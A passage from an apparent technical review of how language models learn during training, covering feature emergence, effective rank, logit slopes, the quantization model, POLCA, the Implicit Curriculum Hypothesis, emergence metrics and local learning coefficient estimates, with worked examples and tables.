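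The order was clearer for features with a known function. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that respond to a repeated token and help predict what followed it mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is expected because an induction head needs information from a previous-token head.

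The late dates are harder to reconcile with Fehlauer and colleagues' finding that models got better at using earlier text at around step 2,000. One possibility is that a few general induction heads form early, and the middle layer later develops many separate features for particular kinds of repetition. Ge and colleagues also studied different model sizes from Fehlauer and colleagues, except for the 160-million-parameter size, and a feature's date depends on the layer examined.

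### Subject–verb agreement

To find out which features affect a prediction, Ge and colleagues used phrases such as "The teachers near the desk", after which the verb should be "are" rather than "is". They compared each phrase with a version in which the noun had the other number and estimated every feature's contribution as

$$\left[f_i(\text{teachers}) - f_i(\text{teacher})\right] \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

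where m is the difference between the logits of the two verbs. If a feature has a strength of 3 in the plural phrase and 0 in the singular one, and each unit of strength adds 0.2 to the difference, its contribution is 0.6. The researchers averaged the gradient over several points between the two versions because the effect of a feature need not be constant.

In the 160-million-parameter model, features for plural nouns appeared first, including one specific to plural subjects. Features that detected phrases such as "near the desk", or the end of such a phrase, appeared later. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. A component can therefore lose importance while the model keeps the ability it once supported.

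Ge and colleagues then removed the highest-ranked features, and in a separate test removed all the others. They ran both tests on two more tasks: continuing a repeated sequence, and identifying who receives something, as in "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to". On all three tasks, a few tens of features were enough to disrupt or restore performance at checkpoints throughout training. These results are causal evidence about how each checkpoint makes its predictions but, like other ablations of saved checkpoints, they cannot show that the later features developed from the earlier ones.

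Information about agreement appears in a model well before it affects the choice of verb. Wang and colleagues trained a probe to predict the number of the upcoming verb from the states of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The probe's selectivity rose fastest at about step 300 of training, while the model's accuracy on a standard test of grammatical sentence pairs rose fastest between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The example "The keys to the cabinet," from He and colleagues, showed a similar delay between the information in a state and the output.

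Wang and colleagues also asked whether the loss was acting on the directions that a probe uses. They measured how much of the loss gradient with respect to the activations lay along those directions, and compared this share with the share expected for random directions. They then subtracted the result for a control probe trained on random labels, and called the difference Concept Energy. They tested twelve properties, including parts of speech and n-gram statistics. Concept Energy first peaked before the steepest rise in probe selectivity for eleven of the properties in the 410-million-parameter model and nine in the 1-billion-parameter model.

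This order suggests that the loss begins to depend on a direction before a probe can read it well, but the order changes with how the events are defined. When Wang and colleagues instead used the point at which half of the total positive Concept Energy had accumulated, that point came first for only four of the twelve properties in each model. They also caution that the measure does not show that a model relies on a property.

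### Expanding and contracting representations

Other researchers have measured the overall arrangement of a model's internal states without identifying particular features. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, collected the final-layer state at the last token of many passages and measured how far these states varied in different directions. If p_i is the share of the total variance along the ith principal direction, the effective rank is

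$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

When the states vary equally in four directions, the effective rank is 4. It falls to 1.18 if one direction accounts for 97 per cent of the variance and the other three for 1 per cent each, even though the states still vary in all four.

Li and colleagues found the same three phases in OLMo 2 and Pythia models:

- While the learning rate was still increasing, the effective rank fell rapidly and the models produced repetitive text that took little account of context.
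- The effective rank then grew to two or three times its previous value.
- Later it fell again, as variance became concentrated in the leading directions.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model went through further expansion and contraction late in training, so the sequence does not always stop after three phases.

During the expansion, the Pythia models' predictions came to match the training corpus more closely. For each token in the answers to a set of trivia questions, Li and colleagues found the longest preceding string that occurred in the corpus and calculated the corpus's next-token probabilities after that string. They then measured how well the models' probabilities for the answers matched the corpus probabilities in rank order. Li and colleagues call this match memorisation, but it mostly reflects short n-grams, because about 89 per cent of the strings had five tokens or fewer.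 The match peaked towards the end of the expansion, while accuracy on the trivia questions improved mainly during the later contraction.

All of this evidence is correlational. The learning rate was also changing, and longer training could improve trivia answers and concentrate the variance without either causing the other. Li and colleagues built toy models in which similar phases arise from cross-entropy training when some tokens are much more common than others and the states have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens. These models make a common cause plausible but do not establish the cause in a full-sized model.

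A drop in effective rank need not mean that a model has discarded information it uses. Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance from fully trained models, and accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, hardly changed. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, it went from 83.8 to 84.9 per cent. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 22.5 per cent, about what guessing among four answers would give. The effective rank depends most on the directions with the largest variance, but the information needed for these answers was mostly in the other directions.

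### The shape of the logits

The output also settles into a regular shape. Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026), in *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, sorted the logits for each prediction from highest to lowest and found that they lie close to a line when plotted against the logarithm of their rank:

$$z_{(r)} \approx \mu - \alpha \ln r$$

Softmax turns this into probabilities proportional to r^(−α), which is Zipf's law applied to a single prediction. A larger slope α concentrates the probability on fewer tokens. If the line held exactly, the tenth most likely token would have about one-fortieth of the first token's probability with a slope of 1.6, and almost two-thirds with a slope of 0.2.

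The table gives the average slope for two Pythia models, along with the R² of a line fitted to the 500 highest logits.

| Step | Slope, 410M | R², 410M | Slope, 1B | R², 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.203 | 0.992 | 0.199 | 0.991 |
| 8 | 0.258 | 0.881 | 0.241 | 0.909 |
| 64 | 0.507 | 0.680 | 0.779 | 0.805 |
| 512 | 1.128 | 0.990 | 1.164 | 0.988 |
| 8,000 | 1.485 | 0.987 | 1.498 | 0.987 |
| 143,000 | 1.571 | 0.987 | 1.618 | 0.986 |

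Untrained models also have a good linear fit, so the fit is not evidence of learning. Narashiman and colleagues obtained an equally good fit by sorting random numbers from a normal distribution. Training changes the slope, which was already above 90 per cent of its final value by step 8,000, less than 6 per cent of the way through the run. There were no measurements between steps 512 and 8,000, so it is unclear when in that interval the slope passed 90 per cent of its final value.

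The fit at step 64 may be poor because the models had not finished learning word frequencies. A model that had exactly learned frequencies following Zipf's law would have a slope of 1 and a perfect fit. Wang and colleagues found that the same two models came closest to unigram frequencies later, at steps 256 and 128. Narashiman and colleagues do not explain the dip or why training leads to slopes in the range they observed.

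The slope describes the model's probabilities, so it cannot be a separate cause of them. In finished models, predictions with steeper slopes tended to give the correct token a higher probability, but the correlation was only 0.11. The slope also cannot show which tokens are most likely, because swapping the logits of "all" and "wasn't" after "so long and thanks for" would leave it unchanged. The probabilities of particular tokens can therefore still change a great deal after step 8,000 while the shape of the model's predictions stays almost the same.

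## Does a smooth loss curve hide sudden learning?

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even when the model learns each skill suddenly, if it learns different skills at different times. The table shows the loss on five imaginary kinds of token, A to E. Each loss follows the same S-shaped curve from 1 to 0, given by 1/(1 + e^((t − m)/250)), where t is the training step. The halfway point m is step 1,000 for A, 2,000 for B, and so on up to 5,000 for E.

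| Step | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 2,500 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3,000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3,500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 4,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.30 |

Between steps 1,500 and 2,500, the loss on B falls from 0.88 to 0.12. Researchers call such a rapid improvement a breakthrough. The average falls by 0.10 every 500 steps, so its graph would look almost straight. Breakthroughs are also hard to see when they affect few tokens. If the loss on 1 per cent of tokens suddenly dropped from 3 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.03.

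But a smooth average is not evidence of hidden breakthroughs, because the last column could be exactly the same if the loss on all five kinds of token had fallen gradually and together. Researchers have to break the loss down to tell these cases apart.

### The quantization model

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that language models learn roughly as the table shows. They suppose that prediction relies on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a network has either learned or not. They expect networks to learn the most useful quanta first. They also assume that usefulness follows a power law, so that the kth most useful quantum matters for a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), where α is a positive constant.

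If every skill lowers the loss on its own tokens by the same amount, the loss that remains after learning n skills is proportional to the combined share of all the others:

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k>n} k^{-(\alpha+1)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}$$

Here L_n is the average loss after the network has learned n skills, and L_∞ is the loss after it has learned all of them. To get a curve over training time, Michaud and colleagues assume that a skill half as common takes twice as many steps to learn. With α = 0.4, the tenth skill takes 25 times as long as the first, and the hundredth about 630 times as long. The average loss declines smoothly even though the network learns each skill suddenly, and each doubling of the training time removes about 18 per cent of the remaining excess over L_∞.

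Michaud and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 subtasks, some much more common than others. Each input named a subtask and contained 100 random bits. The answer was whether three particular bits, chosen separately for each subtask, had an odd or an even sum. A small network made little progress on a subtask for some time and then improved quickly. It generally learned common subtasks first, and its average loss fell smoothly. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but the task encourages sudden learning because a network that uses only two of the three bits predicts no better than chance.

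The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply from one size to the next, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. They suggest that predicting most tokens depends on more than one skill. To predict "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a model has to expect a verb, identify "keys" as the subject and choose the plural form. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if its prediction depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several.

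The hypothesis is difficult to refute with loss curves because it can explain a sharp drop as one skill being learned and a gradual decline as many. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and say that discreteness was probably their riskiest assumption. They also had only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a similar power law of subtasks from a theory of how data are structured, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel.

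To look for quanta directly, Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients in the smallest Pythia model they studied. Similar gradients for two tokens suggest that the model uses the same weights to predict both. One group consisted of tokens that continue a number sequence. But the method places each token in a single group, which is unrealistic if most tokens are polygenic.

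### How POLCA divides up the loss

If predicting a token depends on several skills, the token's loss curve can hide breakthroughs, just as an average over many tokens can. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces a method called POLCA to separate these breakthroughs. It divides each change in a token's loss among the directions in which the weights moved. A direction is a fixed combination of weight changes, such as one weight rising twice as much as another falls.

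The researchers choose the directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the slope of the loss changes as the weights move. At the first checkpoint, they take the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, the Hessian's top eigenvector. At each later checkpoint, they add the most sharply curved direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The weights may just swing back and forth along some of these directions, so the researchers discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run.

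For a token x and a direction b of length 1, the first-order estimate of the change in loss between two checkpoints is

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \big(b \cdot \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\big)\,\big(b \cdot (\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t)\big)$$

where θ_t stands for the weights at checkpoint t. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss along b, and the second is how far the weights moved along b. Suppose the slope is 2 along one direction and the weights move by −0.1, while the slope along a second direction is 0.5 and the weights move by +0.1. The token's loss changes by −0.20 along the first direction and +0.05 along the second, or −0.15 in total.

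The slope changes as the weights move, fastest in the sharply curved directions that POLCA uses. The second-order correction therefore adds half the curvature times the square of the distance moved. If the curvature along the first direction is 4, the correction is ½ × 4 × 0.1², or 0.02, and the change becomes −0.18. Calculating the curvature separately for every token would take too much computation, so the researchers estimate it from the curvature of the average loss, scaled by how much the token's slope changed compared with the average slope.

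Adding up the changes from the start of training gives each token one curve per direction. For each direction, the researchers remove the tokens whose loss rose along it, and a clustering algorithm groups the remaining tokens with similar curves, leaving out any that fit no group. Because the tokens are grouped separately for each direction, one token can belong to several groups.

### Carrying in addition

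Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add two three-digit numbers and give a four-digit answer. In 457 + 268 = 0725, the tens digit is 2 instead of 1 because the units add up to 15 and carry 1. Clusters based on ordinary loss curves largely separated the four digit positions, which the model learned at different times, but did not separate digits that need a carry from digits that don't.

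The table compares ways of forming the clusters. The second column gives the largest share of carries in any one cluster. The third gives the percentage of clusters whose curves bend most sharply, on average, after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off. Kangaslahti and colleagues count these as hidden breakthroughs.

| Basis of the clusters | Highest share of carries (%) | Hidden breakthroughs (%) |
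|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4 | 0 |
| Loss changes assigned to single weights | 79.2 | 1.9 |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2 | 3.1 |
| POLCA, first-order only | 94.8 | 30.7 |
| POLCA | 97.3 | 35.5 |

With random digits, a carry reaches the tens place 45 per cent of the time and the hundreds place 49.5 per cent, so the ordinary loss did little better than chance. The best POLCA cluster consisted almost entirely of carries and contained 74 per cent of the carries that the algorithm had assigned to any cluster. The second-order correction improved the results only slightly.

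The evidence for carrying is stronger than the evidence for hidden breakthroughs. Even random directions produced a cluster with 90 per cent carries, so that finding does not depend much on the Hessian. The hidden breakthroughs almost disappear with random directions, so their number depends heavily on the researchers' choice of directions. Even a curve that declines gradually has a sharpest bend somewhere, so the last column shows when the clusters changed but not how suddenly.

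Addition was also a favourable test, because Kangaslahti and colleagues knew in advance which digits needed a carry, used that knowledge to pick the best cluster, and tuned the clustering settings on this task.

### Grammatical patterns in English

For English, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens of held-out text. Ordinary text has no labels for skills, so they first labelled the clusters automatically by part of speech. A cluster got a simple label if one or two parts of speech made up at least 70 per cent of its tokens, or of the words at a particular position just before them. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one such cluster. They then refined the labels by reading the ten most typical examples.

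One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, two clusters moved in opposite ways. One contained appositive noun phrases, which rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". The other contained similar-looking noun phrases that are not appositive, such as items in a list. Clusters based on the ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training, and the only skill they revealed was continuing a noun made of several tokens.

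These labels depend a lot on human interpretation. Common parts of speech can dominate a cluster, so the 22 directions would be more convincing alongside a count for random groups of tokens. The automatic labels also use only the token and the three tokens before it, so they cannot capture a skill that depends on meaning or distant context. The curves do share their timing, but a reader who sees ten examples with the same timing may find a grammatical rule in them that the model does not use.

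The approximation also has limits. The addition experiment used at most 50 directions to describe movement among 9 million weights, so it may miss some changes in loss. Each direction stays fixed, although a skill may depend on different weights at different times, and one direction may mix several skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues regard the best choice of directions as an open question. They used such small models because the method needs closely spaced checkpoints and a lot of computation.

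A breakthrough along one direction also doesn't necessarily change any probability. If a token's loss drops by 0.2 along one direction and rises by 0.2 along another, its surprisal stays the same. To test whether a direction matters, such as the one for carrying, researchers could undo the movement along it and check whether the model now makes mistakes mainly in sums with a carry.

### The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis

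POLCA groups tokens without a preset list of skills, whereas *What do Language Models Learn and When?* starts with one. Its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis holds that models acquire skills in a stable order and generally learn simple skills before combinations of them. The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" or "b" into "B", and 38 composite ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested checkpoints of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on all 91 tasks. The models came from four families: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, LLM360 and Pythia.

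In the main analysis, a task counts as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answers more than 80 per cent of the questions correctly. The researchers ranked the tasks by when each model learned them, then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of models, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The correlations averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models learned to copy strings and resolve simple pronouns early, then to change letters to capitals. Word forms came next, then translation, and finally harder reasoning and most of the composite tasks.

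The paper describes nine models, which make 36 pairs, but it reports 45 pairs because its table of correlations includes a tenth model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. An appendix covers only the nine models. The average correlation there is 0.86 with a threshold of 50 per cent, and 0.79 when a model must stay above 80 per cent for three checkpoints in a row. The extra model therefore makes little difference to the result.

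The correlation depends heavily on how learning is defined. When the researchers instead dated each task by when a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.53. At 80 per cent of the best score, it was 0.50, and some pairs showed no detectable agreement. The researchers argue that relative thresholds are misleading for weak models. A model whose best score is 10 per cent would pass the halfway mark at 5 per cent, when it can hardly do the task.

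That is a good reason to prefer fixed thresholds, but the date a task passes one depends on how hard the task is as well as when the model learned it. Suppose accuracy on two tasks rises over exactly the same period, to 100 per cent on one and 82 per cent on the other. Accuracy on the first passes 80 per cent four-fifths of the way through its rise, and on the second only when it has almost stopped improving. A fixed threshold therefore dates the first task earlier, while a relative threshold gives both the same date. The researchers also ranked all the tasks a model never learned joint last, so models that fail the same hard tasks will have more similar rankings, even though they learned none of those tasks. Some tasks had only five or ten questions, so one answer could decide whether a model passed.

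### Composite tasks and predicted curves

The evidence that composite tasks come later is more mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, or 71 per cent, the composite appeared no earlier than its component tasks. It came before one component in 19 cases and before both in 3. The paper lists only 38 composite tasks and does not explain how it gets 76 cases from them. Ties also count as support for the claim, and they are likely when checkpoints are about 20 billion tokens apart.

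All three cases in which the composite came before both components involved finding a first letter. In the simple version of that task, the model must find the first letter of a whole phrase, such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composites use single words. The supposed component may therefore be harder than the step the composite needs. The hypothesis concerns how the researchers structured the tasks, and the model may not build its skills in the same way.

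The researchers also used the accuracy curves of other tasks to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training. For each task, they averaged the model's internal states over prompts it had answered correctly to get a single vector. They then predicted the curve of a held-out task with a regression that gave the most weight to tasks with similar vectors. The average R² over 26 composite tasks ranged from 0.68 to 0.84 across models.

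R² here is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it measures how well their shapes match, not their levels. A prediction that rises from 0.1 to 0.5 would score a perfect 1 against an actual rise from 0.2 to 1.0. Average errors in accuracy ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. When the researchers predicted from the simple tasks alone, R² often changed little, but the errors grew by an average of 13.5 points. The simple tasks were thus enough to predict much of the shape of a composite's curve, but not its level.

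Accuracy on most of these tasks rises during training, so even an average of the other curves might correlate well with the held-out curve. The method also needs prompts the model has answered correctly, so it cannot forecast a skill the model never acquires.

Checkpoints 20 billion tokens apart cannot show how abruptly a skill appeared. A Pythia model's predictions have already passed through the unigram and bigram stages by the first of these checkpoints. The results are about the order in which models learn skills over hundreds of billions of tokens, and that order can be stable whether each skill develops gradually or suddenly.

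### Jumps that depend on the metric

The best-known objection to claims of sudden learning began with comparisons of models of different sizes. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these apparent jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric. For example, Quanta Magazine reports that they found larger models got steadily more of the digits right in addition problems. A test that accepts only a completely correct answer can hide such progress, as in the earlier example of a five-token answer.

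*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) disputes some of the smooth metrics used to support this argument, such as the probability of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. A model that learns only that the answer is always A, B, C or D might raise the probability of each letter from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 4. The surprisal of the correct letter would fall from 10.8 to 1.4, even though the model still could not tell right answers from wrong ones.

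The paper makes a similar objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities for all the options. If each of four letters is equally likely to be correct, a model that always gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has an average score of 1.02. A model that always gives each letter 0.25 gets a lower, better score of 0.75, even though it is no better at identifying the correct letter. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the 2024 paper concluded that abilities appear once the pretraining loss falls to a certain level, and that this threshold remains when continuous metrics are used.

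The objection is weak against the artificial subtasks in the quantization model, because Michaud and colleagues measured loss, which reflects small improvements. It also doesn't account for POLCA's results, which are based on the loss on each digit or word. But the choice of directions raises a similar problem, because the share of hidden breakthroughs fell from 35.5 to 3.1 per cent when Kangaslahti and colleagues used random directions.

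The Implicit Curriculum results are more vulnerable to this problem, because every task required an exact match. The metric can affect the order in which tasks appear to be learned, as well as how suddenly. If a model gets each token of an answer right with a probability of 0.9, it will complete a two-token answer correctly 81 per cent of the time, which is above the 80 per cent threshold, but a four-token answer only 66 per cent of the time. The four-token answer passes the threshold only when the probability per token reaches about 0.946. Words in capitals or spelled backwards often take more tokens than ordinary words, so some composite tasks may come later because their answers are longer. Tracking the average surprisal per token of the correct answers would show how much of the order remains without this effect.

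Like the average in the first table, a continuous score averaged over a whole benchmark can rise steadily even if the model learns to answer each question suddenly. The objection shows that a jump in accuracy is weak evidence of how suddenly a model learns, but the same is true of a smooth benchmark curve.

### Training on logic before language

If models acquire skills in a similar order because of the text they learn from, that order should persist when the starting weights change. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) changed the starting weights in *Logic Before Language* by training a model on symbols before any English, which is called pre-pretraining. Their 254-million-parameter model first trained on about 2.5 billion tokens of formal logic, learning to predict the next step of a derivation. For example, the next step after "P implies Q" and "P" might be "Q".

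The researchers then replaced the token embeddings and the output layer with random weights, kept the layers between them, and trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model with entirely random starting weights and to two models that had first learned other symbolic tasks. One had practised simple algorithms such as sorting, and the other formal languages of matching brackets.

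The table gives the final loss on held-out text, converted from the perplexities in the paper, and the average accuracy on 17 tasks from the Implicit Curriculum study.

| Training before English | Final loss | Accuracy on 17 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.414 | 77.3 |
| Algorithms | 2.406 | 76.8 |
| Matching brackets | 2.405 | 80.3 |
| Logic | 2.405 | 87.4 |

The model trained first on logic and the one trained first on brackets finished with the same loss, but their accuracy differed by 7.1 percentage points. Tracking only the loss would not have shown that difference. A standard grammar test would not have shown it either, because all four models reached about 80 per cent within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then hardly improved.

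The size of the benefit is uncertain. Cheng and colleagues ran each condition to the end only once, and they kept only tasks on which at least one of the pre-pretrained models reached 80 per cent. This rule could exclude a task that only the ordinary model learned. They report that the logic model reached an average accuracy of 80 per cent with 36 billion fewer English tokens than the ordinary model. But the ordinary model finished at 77.3 per cent, so if both figures use the same average, it could have reached 80 per cent only temporarily.

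The broad course of learning was the same in all four models. Their internal states first spread over more directions and then concentrated in fewer, as Li and colleagues also found in OLMo 2 and Pythia. The concentration was strongest in the logic model.

It is less clear whether the models learned the 17 tasks in the same order, because the main results concern speed and accuracy. The logic model's advantage was largest in word forms, reading comprehension and composite tasks, and an uneven advantage can change the order. Suppose a model normally learns one task after 20 billion tokens and another after 30 billion. If a different starting point halves only the second number, the model will learn the second task first, after 15 billion tokens. Comparing the order of the tasks across the four runs would show whether it differed, but several ordinary runs with different seeds would also be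 needed to show how much the order varies by chance.

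## What does the shape of the loss around a checkpoint reveal?

Two models can have the same loss but differ in how much their weights can change before the loss rises. Many combinations of small changes might leave one model's predictions as they were, while almost any change might make the other's worse. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, treats this freedom as a sign of how simple a solution is. Neural networks are "singular" models, meaning that many different parameter settings can give the same predictions.

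Most applications to language models come from the research organisation Timaeus and its collaborators. They estimate this freedom at successive checkpoints to find when a model's internal structure changes.

### Two weights that share one job

The predictions of the two-weight network described earlier depend only on the product of w₁ and w₂. If the correct product is 1, the excess loss, meaning the loss above its minimum, is

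$$K(w_1, w_2) = (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$$

Weights of 1 and 1 solve the problem, as do weights of 2 and 0.5 or 4 and 0.25. On a graph with one axis for each weight, the solutions form a curve. The network can move along the curve without changing any prediction, but leaving the curve raises the loss.

We can measure this freedom by looking at the weight settings whose excess loss is below some threshold ε. Their product must lie within √ε of 1, so these settings form a strip along the curve whose width is proportional to √ε. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the strip ten times narrower. If each weight instead had its own correct value, the excess loss might be (w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)². The low-loss region would be a disc of radius √ε, and the same change in ε would make its area 100 times smaller.

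Near a solution, the volume of the low-loss region generally follows the rule

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

as ε approaches zero. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m, the multiplicity, is usually a minor correction. The coefficient is 1/2 for the strip and 1 for the disc. If the correct product were 0, either weight could be zero, and the solutions would form two lines that cross at the origin. The coefficient there is still 1/2, but m is 2. Within the square from −1 to 1, the low-loss region would become only 5.9 times smaller.

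In simple cases, the coefficient is a sum over directions. A direction adds 1/2 if the loss rises with the square of the distance along it, 1/4 if the loss rises with the fourth power, and nothing if the loss does not change. Steepness does not matter, so w² and 100w² both add 1/2. For this reason, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against picturing a low coefficient as a broad valley. The coefficient is closer to a count of the weights that the data determine.

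### Why more data can favour a more complex solution

Watanabe's theory concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every set of weights instead of following one set through training. A region of weights becomes more probable if its loss is lower or if more weight settings share that low loss. The free energy F combines the two effects, and the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For n training examples, it is approximately

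$$F_n \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

where L is the loss of the region's best solution. The first term grows faster than the second, so simplicity matters less as the data increase.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 2.50 and a coefficient of 10, while a more complex one has a loss of 2.49 and a coefficient of 20.

| Training examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | More probable |
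|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,569.1 | 2,628.2 | simple |
| 8,000 | 20,089.9 | 20,099.7 | simple |
| 10,000 | 25,092.1 | 25,084.2 | complex |
| 20,000 | 50,099.0 | 49,998.1 | complex |

The two solutions are equally probable at about 9,100 examples. At 8,000, the simple solution is about 19,000 times as probable as the complex one, while at 10,000 the complex one is about 2,700 times as probable as the simple one. A modest increase in data can therefore abruptly change which solution is more probable, even though both terms grow smoothly.

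Gradient descent, by contrast, follows a single path through the weights, and it can't jump to a distant solution just because that solution has a lower free energy. The number of training steps also isn't the same as n. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge these differences and use the theory as an analogy to help decide what to measure. To support the analogy, they cite experiments on small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their inputs. In these experiments, both Bayesian learning and gradient descent switched rapidly between solutions, and the estimated coefficient changed suddenly at the same time. They say the general connection still needs to be understood.

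### Sampling weights near a checkpoint

Nobody can calculate the low-loss volume of a real language model directly. Researchers instead draw many sets of weights near a checkpoint w* and measure how much higher the loss is on average:

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}_w[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\right]$$

Here ℓ_n is the average loss on a sample of data. The draws come from a distribution that favours low loss and closeness to the checkpoint:

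$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right)$$

A larger nβ shifts the draws more strongly towards low loss, and a larger γ keeps them closer to the checkpoint w*. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, starts at the checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move down the loss gradient, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise.

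The case of a single direction shows why the estimator works. If the excess loss is aw² and there is no pull, the draws follow a normal distribution and their average excess loss is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2 whatever the value of a, as the theory requires.

With the pull, steepness matters after all. If the excess loss is μw²/2, the direction contributes

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{n\beta\mu}{n\beta\mu + \gamma}$$

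With nβ at 20 and γ at 100, close to the values Hoogland and colleagues describe for their two-layer model, a direction with a μ of 100 adds 0.48 to the estimate, but one with a μ of 1 adds only 0.08. Both should add 0.5. A change in the estimate during training may therefore reflect a change in steepness, which does not affect the true coefficient.

The theory also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. If the sampler finds weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint's, the estimate can be negative. Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training when the pull toward the checkpoint is strong enough, but they warn that settings that work for the final checkpoint can fail on earlier ones. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined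 Local Learning Coefficient* that they cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate for transformers, because the true values are unknown. They argue that the estimates probably still rank parts of a model correctly.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They found that standard sampling settings moved each weight in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model by several times its typical size, far enough to change the predictions. When the pull toward the checkpoint was strong enough to prevent this, the draws depended only on the pull and not on the loss. A supposedly local estimate may therefore describe models quite unlike the checkpoint.

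### Stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a transformer with about 3 million parameters, two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward layers. They smoothed the curve and marked a boundary between stages wherever it briefly levelled off. They then looked for changes in the model's predictions and attention heads during each stage.

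| Stage | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predictions approach bigram probabilities |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | The model learns common longer sequences and starts to use word position |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The order matches the one that other researchers found by comparing predictions with n-gram probabilities, but the boundaries here come from a measurement that uses no n-gram counts and requires no prior knowledge of induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues see this as the measurement's main advantage because it might reveal a change that nobody had thought to look for, though someone would still have to work out what had changed.

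The stages and the changes match less closely than the table suggests, because some changes began before the stage in which they became obvious. During the second stage, for instance, the heads that would later form the induction circuit were already starting to read from and write to the same parts of the residual stream. A model also changes in many ways during training, so researchers who search near any boundary are likely to find a change. Other training runs gave similar stages, which makes a chance match less likely, but Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work.

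The third stage is also hard for the theory to explain, because the coefficient fell. In the free-energy example, the model reaches a lower loss with a higher coefficient. A lower coefficient at the same loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider how to fully explain such falls an open problem.

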